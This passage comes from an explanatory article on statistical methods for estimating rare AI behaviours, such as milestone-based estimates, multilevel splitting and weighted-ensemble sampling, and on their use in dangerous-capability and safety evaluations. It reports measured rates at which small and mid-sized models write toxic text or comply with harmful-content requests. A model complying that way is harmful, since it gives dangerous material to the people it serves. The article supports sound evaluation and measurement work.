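Small errors compound over many milestones. If prepared states raise the pass rate from 50% to 55% at each of ten milestones, the product is 2.6 times too high. Detecting the five-point difference with 80% power takes about 1,560 runs from prepared states and as many from states the agent reached, even if the evaluator pools all ten milestones. Measuring the product to within 30% took about 1,100 runs, so a proper test of the assumption takes more runs than the evaluation itself. Runs that continue from the same reached state also tend to have similar outcomes, so the test needs many different reached states.

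When every run fails, as in the 2024 record, the test is impossible because the agent has not reached any later state. Only the first milestone avoids this problem, since it starts where the task itself starts. From its ten failures alone, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that a full trial succeeds at most 31% of the time. Any stronger conclusion depends on the prepared states.

There is little direct evidence about how large the errors are. In one of the tasks that Højmark and colleagues tested, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Runs that continued from these solutions gave an estimate well below the 1% success rate observed in full trials. When the later runs started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. It is hard to say which estimate was closer, because the 1% rate came from a single success in 100 full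 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%.

### Tasks with more than one route

That task was one of ten in the experiment. The tasks came mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and required the agent to use a terminal, run Python code and solve logic and math problems in sequence. Most runs used GPT-4o, and some easier tasks used GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, the researchers compared 100 full trials with 100 runs per milestone. Where possible, the later runs started from states the model had reached itself.

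Under the stricter of two grading rules, a full trial succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. The success rate in full trials then fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. That is about what chance alone would produce, because the rates from full trials are estimates too.

Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. The milestone estimates were consistently too low, and the intervals missed the success rate for seven of the ten tasks, because the agents had found ways to the right answer that skipped a milestone or took the milestones in a different order. Seven misses are too many to be chance, and the prepared states weren't the cause, since the method had worked well from the same states under strict grading.

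Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, and they expect the problem to be worse for other tasks. A programmer can fix the bugs in a large program in many different orders, and a list of milestones describes only one of them. If the planned route succeeds 1% of the time and another route 3% of the time, more milestone runs won't add the missing 3% to the estimate. The estimate will therefore be too low, which understates the risk when the task tests a dangerous capability.

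A modest number of full trials is a useful check on the milestone method. If the method predicts a success rate of 1 in 16,600, the chance of even one success in 100 full trials is only 0.6%. If it predicts 1 in 1,000, one success would not be surprising, at about 10%, but two or more would happen only 0.5% of the time. The check can expose the large underestimates that would do the most harm, but it cannot confirm a low estimate, because 100 failures in 100 trials are still compatible with a true rate of 3%. The trials also show which routes the agent takes.

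Phuong and colleagues used another method for tasks on which the agent made no progress. At each step, the model proposed several actions, ordered from most to least probable, and an expert picked the first that seemed helpful. Picking the action in position i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were far too low and correlated only weakly with actual success rates. Even when the model's first proposal is always right, every step halves the estimate, so a trivial ten-step task gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Safety decisions should not rely on such estimates.

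### Continuing from states the agent has reached

Multilevel splitting doesn't need prepared states. The evaluator starts a group of runs from the beginning of the task and saves a complete copy of the state whenever a run reaches the first milestone. A second group starts from randomly chosen copies, and the evaluator saves a new copy whenever one of these runs reaches the second milestone. This repeats for each later milestone. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that succeed at each stage, as in the milestone method.

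The evaluator can fix the levels in advance or set them from the runs' results. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies the method to communication networks, describes both versions. In the adaptive version, the evaluator ranks the runs by progress, keeps a fixed top share and continues from those runs. The progress score at the cutoff becomes the next level. This version suits tasks without natural milestones, but it needs a score that measures partial progress.

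Because the copies come from the agent's own runs, they include its notes, its mistakes and any overall plan it has chosen. In the refusal example, 20% of the first group would pass the first milestone and all of their continuations would pass the rest, so the estimate would be the correct 20%.

The main statistical weakness is that all the later runs may start from a few early successes. In the task where seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, 100 continuations would share seven starting points, with about 14 from each. If the correlation between continuations from the same point is 1/3, the design effect is 5.4, and the 100 continuations provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The sample-size formula for separate milestones then underestimates the number of runs needed. Using more runs in the first stage helps because it produces more starting points. If no run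 passes the first milestone, splitting cannot proceed.

The copy also has to include everything that affects what happens next, which is not always possible. An evaluator can copy a virtual machine and a conversation, but not a website that has already received the agent's messages.

### First trials on language models

A related method, the weighted ensemble, also keeps some of the unpromising runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text. A model begins many answers at once, each with equal weight. After every few tokens, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare output. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations without changing the group's total weight. The estimated rate is the total weight of the finished answers that contain the output.

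Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look promising, that 5% of continuations from those 10 contain the output, and that continuations from the rest never do. The true rate is then 1 in 2,000. If the evaluator continued each of the 1,000 answers once, they would expect 0.5 occurrences. If they instead ran 500 continuations from the promising group, they would expect 25 occurrences, each with a weight of 0.01/500, which add up to the correct rate of 0.0005. The relative standard error is about 38% with the second method and 141% with the first, so the evaluator would need about 14 times as many ordinary answers to get the same precision.

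Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the measure of progress is, though a poor measure makes the estimate noisier. Being correct on average is an advantage over prepared states, whose errors don't go away with more runs.

So far, the gains on language models have been much smaller than in the example. The researchers first estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a very small model, continues a harmless story with toxic text. For one opening, the rate was about 1 in 81,000. They repeated each method 40 times with 14,336 samples and calculated how many samples ordinary sampling would need to reach the same precision.

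| Measure of progress | Ordinary samples that one sample replaces |
|---|---|
| Model's internal activations early on, then toxicity score (three versions) | 2.16, 2.02 and 1.01 |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 0.18 |

With the toxicity score alone, the method did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words of a story that turns toxic often look harmless. Even the best version would need about 415,000 samples for a relative standard error of 30%, compared with 900,000 for ordinary sampling. This roughly twofold saving in samples is uncertain because it comes from 40 repetitions and is the best result among several versions.

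The paper puts more emphasis on how close the average estimates were to the reference rate, within 1% to 4% for the three versions in the first row. This closeness is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the reference rate is itself imprecise. Only about 13 of the roughly one million ordinary samples used to calculate it were toxic, so it has a relative standard error of 28%.

Two methods learn to produce the rare output, as the changed models used for importance sampling do. With the same number of samples, their estimates varied even more than those from ordinary sampling would have. One of them was the method by Angell and colleagues, which elsewhere had greatly reduced the number of answers needed. Results on a single prompt therefore don't reliably predict how many answers any of these methods will save.

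The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and requests for harmful content. In two of the three categories in the main results, the model complied about 3% to 4% of the time, which is not rare. If the published spreads are standard deviations, as in the first test, the weighted ensemble was no more precise in those two categories than 1,024 ordinary samples would have been. In the third category, where the model complied 1 time in 400, the ensemble seems to have been several times as efficient as ordinary sampling, but that estimate comes from only five repetitions.

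The weighted ensemble had a clear advantage when the definition of the rare output changed after sampling. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, the weighted ensemble's estimate of the new rate was off by 1% to 14%, depending on the measure of progress. The two learned methods underestimated the rate by about 60%, because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. An evaluator who expects to revise the definition of a harmful answer may value this advantage more than a small gain in precision.

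The splitting method of Parulekar and Liu follows the principle of continuing from states a model has reached less closely, because it generates new internal activations from a probability distribution fitted to real ones. In theory, adaptive splitting gives the right answer on average for the distribution it samples from. But if the fitted distribution differs from the real one, the estimate is biased, and more samples do not remove the bias. Generated activations share this weakness with prepared states.

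Neither test involved an agent working through a long task, where splitting could save the most money because each failed full trial is so expensive. A good first test on long tasks would use ones that an agent completes in 2% to 5% of full trials. An evaluator could then estimate the completion rate directly with about 1,000 full trials and check whether splitting gives the same answer for less money.
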